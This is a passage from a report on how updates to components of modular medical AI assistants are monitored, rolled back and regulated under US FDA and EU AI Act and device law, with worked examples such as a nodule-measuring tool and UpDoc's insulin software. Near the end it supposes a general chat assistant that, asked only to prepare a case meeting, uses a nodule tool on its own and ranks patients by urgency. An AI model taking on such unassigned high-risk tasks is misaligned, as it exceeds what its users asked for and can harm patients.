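A fixed test set also goes out of date. It contains no scans from a scanner bought last month, and staff may gradually adjust the prompts until its cases pass. *RADE* recommends adding a set of new cases that differ from the old ones. The hospital should also have doctors check a random sample of real outputs against the patients' records. If they check 50 summaries a month, a fault that affects 2% of summaries has about a 64% chance of appearing in that month's sample, so monthly review will catch common faults quickly but rare ones slowly.

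Alarms can detect changes between reviews. Suppose the nodule tool normally finds a nodule in 30% of its 200 weekly scans. By chance alone, that share will almost always stay between about 20% and 40%, so the software could alert someone when the share falls outside that range. The hospital could set similar alarms for failed tool calls, requests in which the assistant called no tool, and unusually large volumes. An alarm does not identify the cause, but rerunning the stored cases will usually show whether a change in the software or in the mix of patients is more likely.

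Detailed logs make the cause of a problem easier to find. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a system that records the version, inputs and outputs of every tool call, while a monitoring agent reviews the logs in batches. In one case, a data field had a different type in the live system than in the test system. Code that a model wrote anew for each task silently adapted to the difference, whereas a fixed tool produced the same error every time, which revealed where the problem was. In another case, a tool passed its tests, but the monitoring agent detected that it was returning too many positive results after release.

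The probes that Chauvin and colleagues developed to detect changes in the hosted model itself are cheap enough to run every hour. The 2025 method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, and the 2026 method averaged 52 cents. A hospital could run one of these probes regularly and run the full test set only when the probe detects a change.

### Rolling back

When an update goes wrong, the quickest fix is often to restore the previous version. This works only if the old version still exists and the other components still work with it. Suppose the new version of a nodule tool returns the volume in a field named "volume_mm3", while the old version used "volume". If the hospital has already rewritten its prompt and connecting software for the new name, restoring the old tool alone will break the connection.

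Some developers set a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero so that results vary less. The version of Anthropic's interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects that setting for every model. If a hospital had validated an older Claude model at temperature zero, then moved to a newer model and the new interface, it would have to restore both the old model and the old interface to return to its validated configuration.

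Rolling back the software also leaves its earlier results uncorrected. If the new tool measured volumes 10% too high for a month, those volumes remain in the patients' records. At the next scan after the rollback, an unchanged nodule will seem to have shrunk by about 9%, and a growing one may seem stable. The hospital should record the tool's version with every measurement and remeasure the old scan before comparing results from different versions.

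It is therefore safer to save and restore the whole configuration, including the prompts, descriptions, documents and interface version. The hospital should also practise restoring it before it needs to. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which any new version of the underlying model suspends the agent until it passes validation again, with no exceptions for agents in the two highest-risk groups. This is reasonable where staff can do the work by hand in the meantime. But the hospital can't apply the rule to a change the supplier never announces, so it would still need the probes and alarms.

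### Freezing the whole system or replacing one part

A single model on a hospital's own computers is the easiest system to freeze. The hospital can save the weights, software and settings together, and the test results stay valid for longer because so little can change. But if the hospital finds that the model mismeasures nodules near the chest wall, for example, it has to live with the fault, stop using the model for nodules, or have someone retrain it.

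In a modular system, the hospital can switch off the nodule tool the same day and leave the guideline search running. It can then install a corrected version or another supplier's tool after testing it, subject to any review the FDA requires of vendors' changes.

The disadvantage of a modular system is that more parts can change. Suppose each hosted component changed at random 0.86 times a year, the average rate at the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored. One component would have about a 42% chance of going a year unchanged, and five would have about a 1% chance of all doing so. Real tools may change more or less often than hosted language models, so these figures are only illustrative, but a hospital with five suppliers clearly has more release notes to review than a hospital with one.

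Version drift depends as much on who runs the components as on the design. An outside company can change or withdraw a single model it hosts, just as it can a hosted orchestrator. A hospital can freeze a modular system almost completely by running the orchestrator and tools itself and saving copies of the documents and web pages the system uses. The hospital can still replace individual parts, but it needs enough technical staff to run all of them. A hospital without those staff could at least keep the measuring tools on its own computers, pin the hosted orchestrator to one version, and have a second orchestrator tested and ready.

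## What United States device law asks when a component changes

A nodule tool, a language model and a prompt can change at different times, and in the United States some of those changes need the FDA's permission first. Ferber and colleagues argued that developers could bring each tool in a modular system into compliance separately. US law supports part of that claim. A company can get its nodule tool cleared, and later update it, without involving the makers of any other tool. But a product that combines the tool with a language model may need its own review.

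### Intended use and the rule on changes

The FDA authorises a device for an intended use, such as finding and measuring nodules in people screened for lung cancer. Software generally counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, though Congress has exempted some kinds. There are three main routes to market. In a 510(k) submission, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for low- and moderate-risk devices with no predicate, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices.

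The rule on later changes appears in the clearance letter that the FDA sent in December 2025 to UpDoc, a company that makes insulin software. The maker of a device cleared through a 510(k) must file a new one before it makes either of these changes:

- a major change in the intended use
- a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for example a significant change in design

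The maker applies this test itself before releasing the change. An improvement can meet the second condition, because making a tool much more accurate changes its effectiveness. If the maker wrongly decides that no submission is necessary, the FDA can treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and may seize it or seek an injunction.

If Fujifilm corrected a spelling mistake on the nodule tool's results screen, it would only have to record the change. If it retrained the tool to measure small nodules differently, it would probably need a new 510(k), unless the FDA had authorised the change in advance. If a hospital's supplier replaced the language model that calls the tool, Fujifilm would have nothing to file, because its own device would be the same. The company that sells the combined assistant would have to decide whether its product had changed.

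### Products with regulated and unregulated functions

An assistant that measures nodules may also write appointment letters, a function the FDA does not regulate. FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) explains how the agency treats products that combine such functions. A function is a distinct purpose of the product, so software that stores, transfers and analyses data has three. The FDA reviews the functions that need review and considers the others only for their effect on the reviewed ones. Functions that don't need review include software that is not a device, devices exempt from review, and low-risk devices for which the agency has chosen not to enforce its rules.

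In the United States, one device may have several functions, so Ferber and colleagues went too far in writing that regulators expect a device to serve a single purpose. An all-purpose model poses a harder problem because its functions have no clear limit. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for an advisory committee, FDA noted that it may struggle to classify a device by risk if the intended use is not well defined. It also wrote that foundation models are not generally intended for use as devices. The companies that build medical products on them are usually not the ones that train them.

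The FDA suggests that makers judge whether an unregulated function affects a regulated one by asking, among other things, whether the first supplies data for a critical calculation, whether the two share code or memory, and whether they appear on the same screen. If the effect could be harmful, the maker has to describe it in the submission and test for it. If there is no effect, the maker can leave the function out of the submission, so a cleared product may contain features that the FDA never assessed.

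The same test applies after clearance. A maker that changes an unregulated function must assess whether the change could significantly affect the function that the FDA reviewed. A new template for appointment letters would pass easily. A new orchestrator would need closer assessment, even if the maker considered it outside the regulated function, because it selects which scan the nodule tool measures and so supplies data for a critical calculation.

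This policy favours modular systems over a single general model, whose functions share weights. The FDA recommends keeping regulated functions as separate as possible in design, code and data, because separation makes independent review easier. Separate tools still share a prompt, so a maker would have to test whether one tool's description affected the use of another before claiming that the functions were separate.

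The FDA assumes in its advice that one manufacturer designs the whole product, analyses its risks and keeps the records. This makes the advice hard to apply to a hospital that assembles an assistant from several companies' products.

### The three parts of a change plan

A maker that expects to keep improving its software can ask the FDA to authorise future changes along with the device. Congress wrote this arrangement, called a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), into law in December 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change that follows the plan needs no new submission if the device remains safe and effective.

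The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends a plan with three parts. The FDA described the same parts in detail in the December 2024 edition. The example in the last column is invented.

| Part | What the maker writes | A plan for the nodule tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make, and how the changed device should perform | Retrain on more screening scans to measure nodules of 4–8 mm more accurately, with the same inputs, outputs and users |
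| Modification protocol | How it will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance | Test on 300 new scans from three hospitals that supplied no training data; release only if the volume error for small nodules falls and the tool finds as many large ones as before |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests and other measures control the risks | Growth is easier to spot, but old and new volumes may not be comparable, so the software remeasures the earlier scan |

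The protocol matters most because the FDA will not review the retrained tool before it is used on patients. The agency recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. If the retrained tool misses a pass mark, the company can't release it under the plan. The company can then drop the change or file a new submission for it. Releasing the tool anyway would deviate from the plan and carry the same legal risks as skipping a required submission.

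A plan can cover both retraining that engineers start by hand and retraining that happens automatically. The FDA must authorize the plan, so a company with a product already on sale has to file a further submission to add one. A competitor that later uses the device as its predicate must compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, each new device could be slightly worse than the last and still count as equivalent.

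Users must be able to tell which version they have. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, reports that each new version or model needs a new unique device identifier, which a hospital can store with each measurement to record the version used. The firm also reports that update procedures should cover monitoring in real use, with triggers and plans for rolling back.

### A better tool or a new use

Suppose the FDA had authorised the invented plan above for Fujifilm's tool, which it cleared as an aid to radiologists who are reading a screening scan. The company might want to make several kinds of change:

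| Change | Would a plan be likely to cover it? |
|---|---|
| Measure small nodules more accurately | Yes, if the plan describes the change and the tool passes the tests |
| Accept scans from another make of scanner | Probably, if the plan names the change and requires tests on those scanners |
| Measure nodules in patients who already have cancer | Usually not, because the clearance is for people in screening |
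| Estimate whether a nodule is malignant | No, because the clearance excludes this use |
| Send volumes to a language model for doctors who don't open the scan | Usually not, because the clearance assumes a radiologist is reading the same scan |

The two changes differ in what the FDA can judge in advance, because it must be satisfied about every change listed in a plan before it authorises the plan. For a more accurate measurement, the company can specify the test beforehand, since expert radiologists can outline the new nodules just as they outlined the old ones. To show that the tool recognises cancer, the company would need biopsies or years of follow-up, a different measure of success, and an assessment of what happens to patients whose cancer the tool calls harmless. A new device function requires this evidence, and meeting a pass mark for measuring volume would not provide it.

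The last row of the table applies to the hospital's assistant. Connecting the tool requires no training and may take an afternoon, but it can change who uses the measurement and for what. A PCCP for the nodule tool would not authorise the language model that calls it.

### UpDoc's insulin software

UpDoc's product, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, shows what a real plan contains. The FDA received the submission (K253281) on 29 September 2025 and cleared it 85 days later, on 23 December. A clinician first enters a treatment plan with the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for adjustment. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, missed doses and symptoms by typing, voice or chat, and the software returns the next instruction.

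According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the cloud software has a Conversation Service and a separate Clinical Service. Instructions come from the clinician's plan, and by default a dose can change by no more than 20% at a time. If a patient reports a symptom outside the plan, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The company tested the software, its security and whether people could use it safely, but ran no clinical trial for the submission. The predicate device, d-Nav, already calculated insulin doses from a clinician's settings.

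UpDoc's own summary lists five categories of change in its PCCP. (The FDA's decision summary announces six but also lists five.)

1. Adjusting default values and definitions, such as the number of glucose readings in an average.
2. Adding newly approved insulins.
3. Adding dosing features, such as allowing for the carbohydrate in a meal.
4. Changing the interface, for example by adding Spanish or Mandarin.
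5. Accepting the same data by new means, such as Apple HealthKit or another glucose monitor.

UpDoc requires every automated test to pass, imported readings to match typed ones exactly, and unit conversions to produce no errors. Every change must also keep the dosing calculation deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. UpDoc can set such strict criteria because ordinary code does the calculation. The maker of a neural network that measures nodules would have to use statistical criteria.

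The third category is surprisingly broad, since allowing for carbohydrate adds to what the product does. The addition still serves the original purpose of adjusting insulin under a clinician's plan, and UpDoc's summary limits it to options within the cleared dosing logic. None of the categories mentions replacing a language model, though the model may be the part of the product that changes soonest. UpDoc would have to decide under the ordinary rule whether such a replacement needed a new 510(k).

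### Whether UpDoc is a generative AI device

McGuireWoods reports that on 25 June 2026 UpDoc announced FDA clearance of what it describes as the first medical software with patient-facing large language models. UpDoc's account conflicts with press statements that no regulated generative AI device is on the US market. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes a language model that handles the conversation and a locked algorithm that sets the dose.

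The FDA's documents on K253281 never mention a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that they identify no foundation model, version or prompt. In June, Innolitics could not rule out that the announcement referred to a newer clearance. It did find that an FDA device database listed the product as in commercial distribution. It also cites a 2024 news report that UpDoc's technology used several language models, including GPT-4. By August, Innolitics was treating K253281 as the clearance of a language-model function.

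The conflict comes partly from how "GenAI-enabled device" is defined. The FDA's 2024 committee paper used the term for a device in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. Someone could reasonably exclude UpDoc because patients can type in their readings and fixed rules set the dose, while someone who sees the conversation as the point of the product would include it. Saying flatly that no such device is on the market is therefore out of date or at least misleading, although UpDoc is not a precedent for a language model that chooses the treatment.

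The clearance is encouraging for the modular approach because it suggests that a company can get a 510(k) for a product that puts a conversational model in front of a tested calculation. The main remaining risk is that the model passes the calculator a wrong value. It might record a glucose reading of 180 as 108, for example, and the calculator would then work as designed but compute the dose from the wrong reading. However, the FDA cleared UpDoc's product as a whole, not the conversational model and the calculator as separate parts for other companies to combine.

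### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency wrote that it changes no policy, sets no expectations for future submissions, and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on changes to AI devices in 2019 and had authorised the first predetermined change control plans by 2020, but it did not issue final guidance on them until December 2024.

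The FDA's discussion paper is still the clearest sign of how the agency might treat an assistant with tools. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes its statement that the FDA would evaluate the final device as configured for real use, "not the foundation model standing alone". A language model's high score on a medical exam would therefore not be enough, nor would a good test of the nodule tool alone.

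The amount of evidence needed would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A cardiovascular risk score ranks low on independence, while software that starts treatment without supervision ranks highest. Since nobody can test every possible conversation, the FDA is considering an approach modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. The maker would first test the device on benchmarks, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. This second step could use old patient records, a silent trial, actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, or a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study.

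The paper proposes ten areas for benchmarks. Four of them bear directly on an assistant with tools, and the examples here apply them to nodules:

| Area | What a test of the nodule assistant could check |
|---|---|
| Working as an agent | Does it notice when the tool returns an error or measures the wrong scan, and does it stop for a person before an irreversible step? |
| Handling numbers | Does it convert units correctly and question a nodule of 300 mm? |
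| Staying within scope | Does it decline to say whether a nodule is malignant, however the doctor asks? |
| Reliability | Does it report the same volume when the doctor rewords the request? |

After a change, the maker could run the benchmarks again and compare the results with those from before the device went on sale. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options for controlling changes range from a note in the maker's records to prior FDA authorisation, with PCCPs as one option in between.

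The amount of retesting a modular assistant needs depends on where the FDA draws that line. If ten tools each changed twice a year and every change required the full set of benchmarks, the assistant's maker would run the set 20 times a year, while the maker of a single model updated quarterly would run it four times. The modular maker would keep its advantage only if it could show that a new nodule tool, for example, left most of the results unchanged, and so rerun only the relevant benchmarks.

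The agency also asks whether agents need extra evaluation or oversight because they take several steps on their own, call outside tools and give people fewer chances to check their work. According to Covington, the agency proposes no separate framework for agents and accepts that some may not be devices.

### Model updates by a supplier

A device maker might not control the language model in its product. The FDA asks how makers should detect and assess changes that the model's supplier makes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. Innolitics advises companies to negotiate now for fixed model versions and advance notice of changes.

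Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days before retiring a model may be too short for a maker that needs a new 510(k) for the replacement. UpDoc's 510(k) took 85 days from receipt to clearance, not counting preparation, so a maker that started work only when the notice arrived could be without its product for weeks. A PCCP that covered the replacement would help, but the maker would have to write pass marks for a model that did not yet exist. That may be possible if the marks measure the finished device's performance, such as how often it sends the right scan to the nodule tool.

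The paper's other idea for outside models is a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. A model developer would give the FDA confidential information, and device makers could refer to it in their submissions with the developer's permission. Innolitics lists possible contents, including the model's design, the sources of its training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) compares this to a gel capsule supplier telling the FDA how it makes its capsules without telling the drug companies that buy them.

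The file would save some paperwork, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a submission would not authorise the model for any device use and that each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. Model developers may also have little reason to take part, as the FDA acknowledges, because medical devices are a small part of their business and the information is valuable to competitors. Innolitics thinks a file could still help a developer win medical customers.

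### Positions before the October deadline

The sharpest disagreement in published responses is over whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain clearance, strongly favours this and said it would file a comment. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company, whereas monitoring continues after the model changes. In 2024, it proposed nightly tests that would also detect unannounced changes by a cloud supplier.

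Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist at a law firm, is more sceptical in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered this kind of trade before, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, and that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names.

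Innolitics is right that a test before sale goes out of date, but monitoring finds a fault only after it has reached patients. Suppose 2% of an assistant's 1,000 monthly case summaries contain a wrong nodule volume. About 20 patients would be affected in the first month, and a review of a small sample could easily miss them all. That risk might be tolerable for a summary that a radiologist checks against the scan, but much less so for an insulin dose that a patient takes at home. The FDA's two scales of risk would allow it to accept monitoring in place of a test before sale for the first kind of product and refuse it for the second.

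The two also differ on how to judge free-text answers. Innolitics wants language models to do much of the grading after people have graded a smaller set, because doctors' time is expensive. It reports that the FDA would expect such a grader to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer, as a human expert would have to be. Lenz raises a more basic problem: a maker normally derives its pass marks from requirements written during design, and the paper does not explain how to write those requirements for a device whose answers vary. The agency has suggested comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a typical one. For a nodule assistant, the maker would still have to decide how large an error in volume is acceptable, and how often, before a comparison could show whether an update had passed.

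## What European law asks when a component changes

In the European Union, a company that sells a nodule tool must comply with the Medical Device Regulation and, from August 2028, with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Both laws rely on conformity assessment, in which a maker shows before sale that its product meets EU requirements. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent certifier called a notified body checks the maker's evidence. A later change can require a new assessment and, under the AI Act, can make a hospital legally responsible for a system that somebody else built.

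### The 2026 amendments and the new dates

The AI Act classifies two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants. The second is AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs third-party assessment. A nodule tool normally belongs to the second group.

EU lawmakers postponed the rules for both groups in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The stated reason is the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and national authorities. Until August 2028, a company that changes a medical device has to follow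 device law but not the AI Act's test for changes.

The amendments let notified bodies that already certify devices assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the device rules begin. These bodies can apply for full designation at any time, but if many apply late, device makers may have trouble finding a designated body when they first need one.

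### The test for a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification, and the 2026 amendments left the definition alone. A change to a system already on sale or in use is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

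The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. If a change is substantial, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment. The definition of a substantial change does not require compliance to get worse, so a large gain in accuracy could count, as could a loss.

A new assessment doesn't always mean repeating every test. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, traces this idea to the Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules, under which a maker need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. This helps makers of modular systems, who can more easily argue that a new nodule tool did not change the guideline search. They would still need evidence, because Seo and colleagues found that a new tool can interfere with an old one.

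Schnurr suggests sorting changes by the layer of the system they affect. The last column of the table applies these layers to the nodule assistant.

| Layer | Schnurr's examples | A change to the nodule assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuning on different data, adding new types of input | The supplier fine-tunes the orchestrator on one hospital's case summaries |
| System | Adding external tools or data sources, revising the system prompt | The hospital connects a tool that measures lymph nodes |
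| Safeguards | Reconfiguring filters, changing safety thresholds | The software starts to accept volumes that it used to reject as implausible |
| Organisation | Changing human oversight or the responsibility for monitoring | Doctors stop opening the scan before the case meeting |

Only the first row involves retraining. A developer who adds a capability by connecting a tool is therefore not automatically exempt, and a hospital could affect compliance without changing any software.

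### Changes planned in the first assessment

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. Under Article 43(4), if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. The exemption in Article 3(23) is broader, because it covers any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment. This resembles the change plans that the FDA authorises. Planned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

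Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice. A company could have its nodule tool assessed quickly for one make of scanner and one fixed threshold. Or it could have the assessment cover three makes of scanner, a range of thresholds and yearly retraining, with tests for each. The broader assessment would cost more, but the company and its customers would later face fewer changes whose legal status is unclear.

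In one recruitment example, a retailer buys a system that the vendor had assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be substantial if the first assessment did not anticipate them. It is much less clear what should happen if the retailer only extends the system to all its advertised jobs, retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu.

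The cut-off also matters for hospitals, since the AI programs in the British and Swiss breast screening studies needed new thresholds. If the supplier's first assessment did not cover local thresholds, the hospital will not know whether changing one counts as a routine adjustment or a substantial modification.

### How a hospital can become the provider

Under the AI Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses it. A hospital that buys an assistant is normally a deployer and has lighter duties. Under Article 25, the hospital can become a provider in two ways that matter here.

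Under European law, a hospital can become the provider of an AI system without retraining it. Suppose a supplier had a high-risk oncology assistant assessed for drafting treatment recommendations from patient records, and the hospital connects a nodule tool that the assessment did not foresee. If this is a substantial modification and the assistant remains high-risk, the hospital becomes the provider of the modified assistant. The hospital also becomes the provider if it sets up a system that is not high-risk, such as a general chat assistant, to measure nodules and recommend follow-up scans, because this changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one.

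The new provider is responsible for the conformity assessment, the technical documentation and the monitoring of the system in use. Few hospitals have the staff for this, so asking the supplier to make the change would usually be safer, since the supplier would then remain the provider.

If a hospital does become the provider, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to give it the necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless the original provider had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Companies that sell general models have an obvious reason to include this restriction in their terms. Article 25(4) separately requires suppliers of tools and components in a high-risk system to agree in writing what help they will give, and it has no such exception. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a company that has forbidden high-risk modification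 could still owe help under Article 25(4).

The Act also does not appear to require a customer that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A company that serves a general model to thousands of customers online could hardly check what each of them does with it. Component makers may therefore not know which systems their components are now part of.

### The exemption for older systems

According to Recital 39 of the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, a company that lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly after that date, the system must meet all the requirements, including the conformity assessment.

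This exemption gives companies a reason to leave their products unchanged. Suppose a company sells its first nodule tool in July 2028 and learns a year later that retraining would make the tool more accurate for small nodules. If the retraining counts as a significant change to the design, the company has to bring the whole product into line with the AI Act before it can sell the better version, but it can sell the old version for years without doing so. Device law would still require it to deal with a dangerous fault, but many improvements are not urgent enough to fall under that requirement. The exemption also gives companies a reason to rush a first unit onto the market before the rules begin.

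If a company sells an orchestrator and ten tools as a single product, redesigning one tool might end the exemption for the whole product. Selling the tools as separate products limits that risk to the redesigned tool, but a hospital that buys them separately has to connect them itself and may become the provider of the combined system.

For older systems, the amendments also use a different phrase, a "significant change" to the design, where Article 3(23) uses "substantial modification". It is unclear from the recital whether the two mean the same thing. An older system never had an assessment under the AI Act in which its maker could have planned later changes, so it is doubtful whether the exemption for planned changes could apply to it. Device makers faced a similar problem when the Medical Device Regulation replaced earlier rules. Devices with old certificates received a transitional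 period, and an EU expert group had to publish a flowchart and worked examples to explain which changes were significant.

### Four hospital systems and one planned update

The most useful example in Schnurr's paper is a large hospital that uses four high-risk AI systems from different vendors for its surgical patients. None of them is a language model. Each has passed its own conformity assessment and works acceptably alone. The hospital's information system sends results from one to the next.

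| System | What it does | What it takes from another system |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates the risk of death or major complications within 30 days of an operation | Nothing |
| B | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give during the operation | A's risk rating, so that it treats high-risk patients more cautiously |
| C | Warns ward staff when a patient is deteriorating | A's risk class, which sets how easily an alarm goes off |
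| D | Helps to allocate beds and plan discharges | C's estimate of the chance of deterioration |

The vendor of System A now releases a routine update, with these consequences:

1. The vendor recalibrates A on a larger and more recent group of patients. It becomes more accurate for elderly people.
2. The vendor had declared this kind of change in a plan, so the update is probably not a substantial modification of A.
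3. A's scores now have a different meaning. A patient whom the old version rated as high-risk may fall into a lower class, although nothing about the patient has changed.
4. B and C may receive scores outside the range on which their vendors validated them. C may get worse at its job even though its own software is the same, because A's update has broken one of the assumptions behind C's tests.
5. D uses C's estimates, so the change can also affect who gets a bed in intensive care and who goes home.
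6. Nobody has modified B, C or D. No single system has undergone a substantial modification, yet the risk of the whole pathway has changed.

This could hurt patients, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the old version of A put 300 of 1,000 elderly patients in the high-risk class and the new version puts 200 there. The other 100 now get C's looser alarm settings, which are meant to spare nurses false alarms. If ten of them deteriorate, and C would have caught nine with the tight settings but catches seven with the loose ones, staff miss two more patients. The update could also do more good than harm, since its scores are more accurate and nurses who hear fewer false alarms may respond faster to real ones. The hospital can't tell whether the update helps or harms patients overall without testing the four systems together.

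None of the four vendors is well placed to run that test. A's vendor may not know that C uses its scores, and C's vendor may not know that A has changed. The AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. This monitoring could reveal the missed patients, but only after staff had missed them. Only the hospital can see the whole pathway, and under the Act it is probably still only a deployer.

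If a single company sold the four systems as one product, it would be the provider of the whole product, and would have to check whether an update to A affected compliance anywhere in the chain. The same goes for the nodule assistant. European law deals with a modular system fairly well when one company assembles it and is responsible for it, but badly when a hospital connects parts from several vendors. Until the law is clearer, such a hospital could require A's vendor to announce updates in advance, and run stored cases through all four systems before accepting one.

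### A new underlying model

In another version of the recruitment example, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside its product with a newer one, and the product's accuracy changes significantly. Schnurr says that whether this is a substantial modification depends on the first assessment. If the vendor planned for such replacements in that assessment, the change may fall outside the definition. Otherwise, it may be a substantial modification.

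The vendor of a nodule assistant would face the same question each time its orchestrator's supplier retired a model. As with an FDA change plan, it could set pass marks for the finished product in advance, but whether a certifier would accept so general a plan is an open question. (The general model has rules of its own, which can make a company that modifies it heavily the provider of a new model.)

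A vendor might want to try the new model on real cases before adopting it. Companies often do this with an A/B test, which sends a random share of users to the new version. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions, so an A/B test inside a product already in use could count as deploying a modified system. Article 60 allows such tests with a testing plan, oversight by the authorities and the informed consent of the people involved. It originally covered only the listed uses, but the 2026 amendments extended it to regulated products such as medical devices. Vendors must still follow the other laws on testing devices.

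### A general assistant that gains tools

The law is hardest to apply when a company uses a general chat assistant that nobody sells as high-risk. If the company uses it to build a program that ranks job applicants, it has clearly changed the assistant's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If personnel staff use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates, and then rank the candidates themselves, it is less clear whether the company becomes a provider. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers.

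Then the assistant's provider adds planning and the ability to use outside tools. The assistant can now act much more on its own and may carry out a high-risk task that nobody chose to give it. Suppose a hospital has connected such an assistant to its records and image archive. A doctor asks it to prepare Thursday's case meeting. It finds the nodule tool, measures the nodules, and lists the patients in order of urgency. The provider sold a general assistant, the hospital bought it for paperwork, and the doctor asked for an agenda. Article 25 depends on somebody having changed the system's purpose, and here nobody may have done so.

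Schnurr leaves open who should be responsible. A general assistant also has no first conformity assessment to compare the new version with, so the test in Article 3(23) can't be applied. For now, a hospital can reduce the problem by controlling which tools a general assistant can access. Without access to the nodule tool, for example, the assistant can't start using it as a medical device on a doctor's behalf.

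### Schnurr's recommendations and the missing guidelines

Schnurr addresses six recommendations mainly to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees much of the Act:

1. Give companies workable criteria for when a change affects compliance, with lists of changes that do and don't count.
2. Say how far a system's purpose can widen before the change is substantial, and keep routine updates outside the rule.
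3. Explain how the rules apply to general assistants and agents that have no first assessment, and to risks that arise from several systems working together.
4. Draw a clear line between testing, internal use and sale.
5. Specify what the original provider owes the new one, and who must tell whom about a change.
6. Align terms that different EU laws define differently, and keep national authorities consistent.

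The second recommendation includes a safeguard that deserves more attention than the paper gives it. If the AI Office lets small updates through, it could require a periodic check on whether a series of them adds up to a substantial modification. Ten updates that each lowered a tool's sensitivity by half a percentage point would together lower it by five points, and a hospital would almost certainly not notice any single drop. Comparing each new version with the one the certifier assessed, rather than the previous one, would solve much of the problem.

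The third recommendation covers the four hospital systems, but it is for guidance on where the modification lies and who is responsible, not for testing the combined pathway. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series, though according to the paper they bear no responsibility for its contents. Companies that update their software often would benefit from a lenient rule on routine updates but would be burdened by the periodic check, so the proposals do not only favour them.

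The Commission is legally required to publish guidelines on how to apply the rules on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*), which should answer some of these questions. Schnurr described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and they do not appear to have come out by early December. The Commission has published separate draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. A company planning a product for 2028 therefore has the definition, the Blue Guide and examples from neighbouring laws, but no official list of which changes to an AI system are substantial.

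### The proposed revision of device law

The European Commission proposed a reform of the medical device regulations in December 2025, and two parts of it could change much of this for medicine. The first would let a manufacturer agree a change control plan with its notified body, much as American manufacturers can with the FDA.

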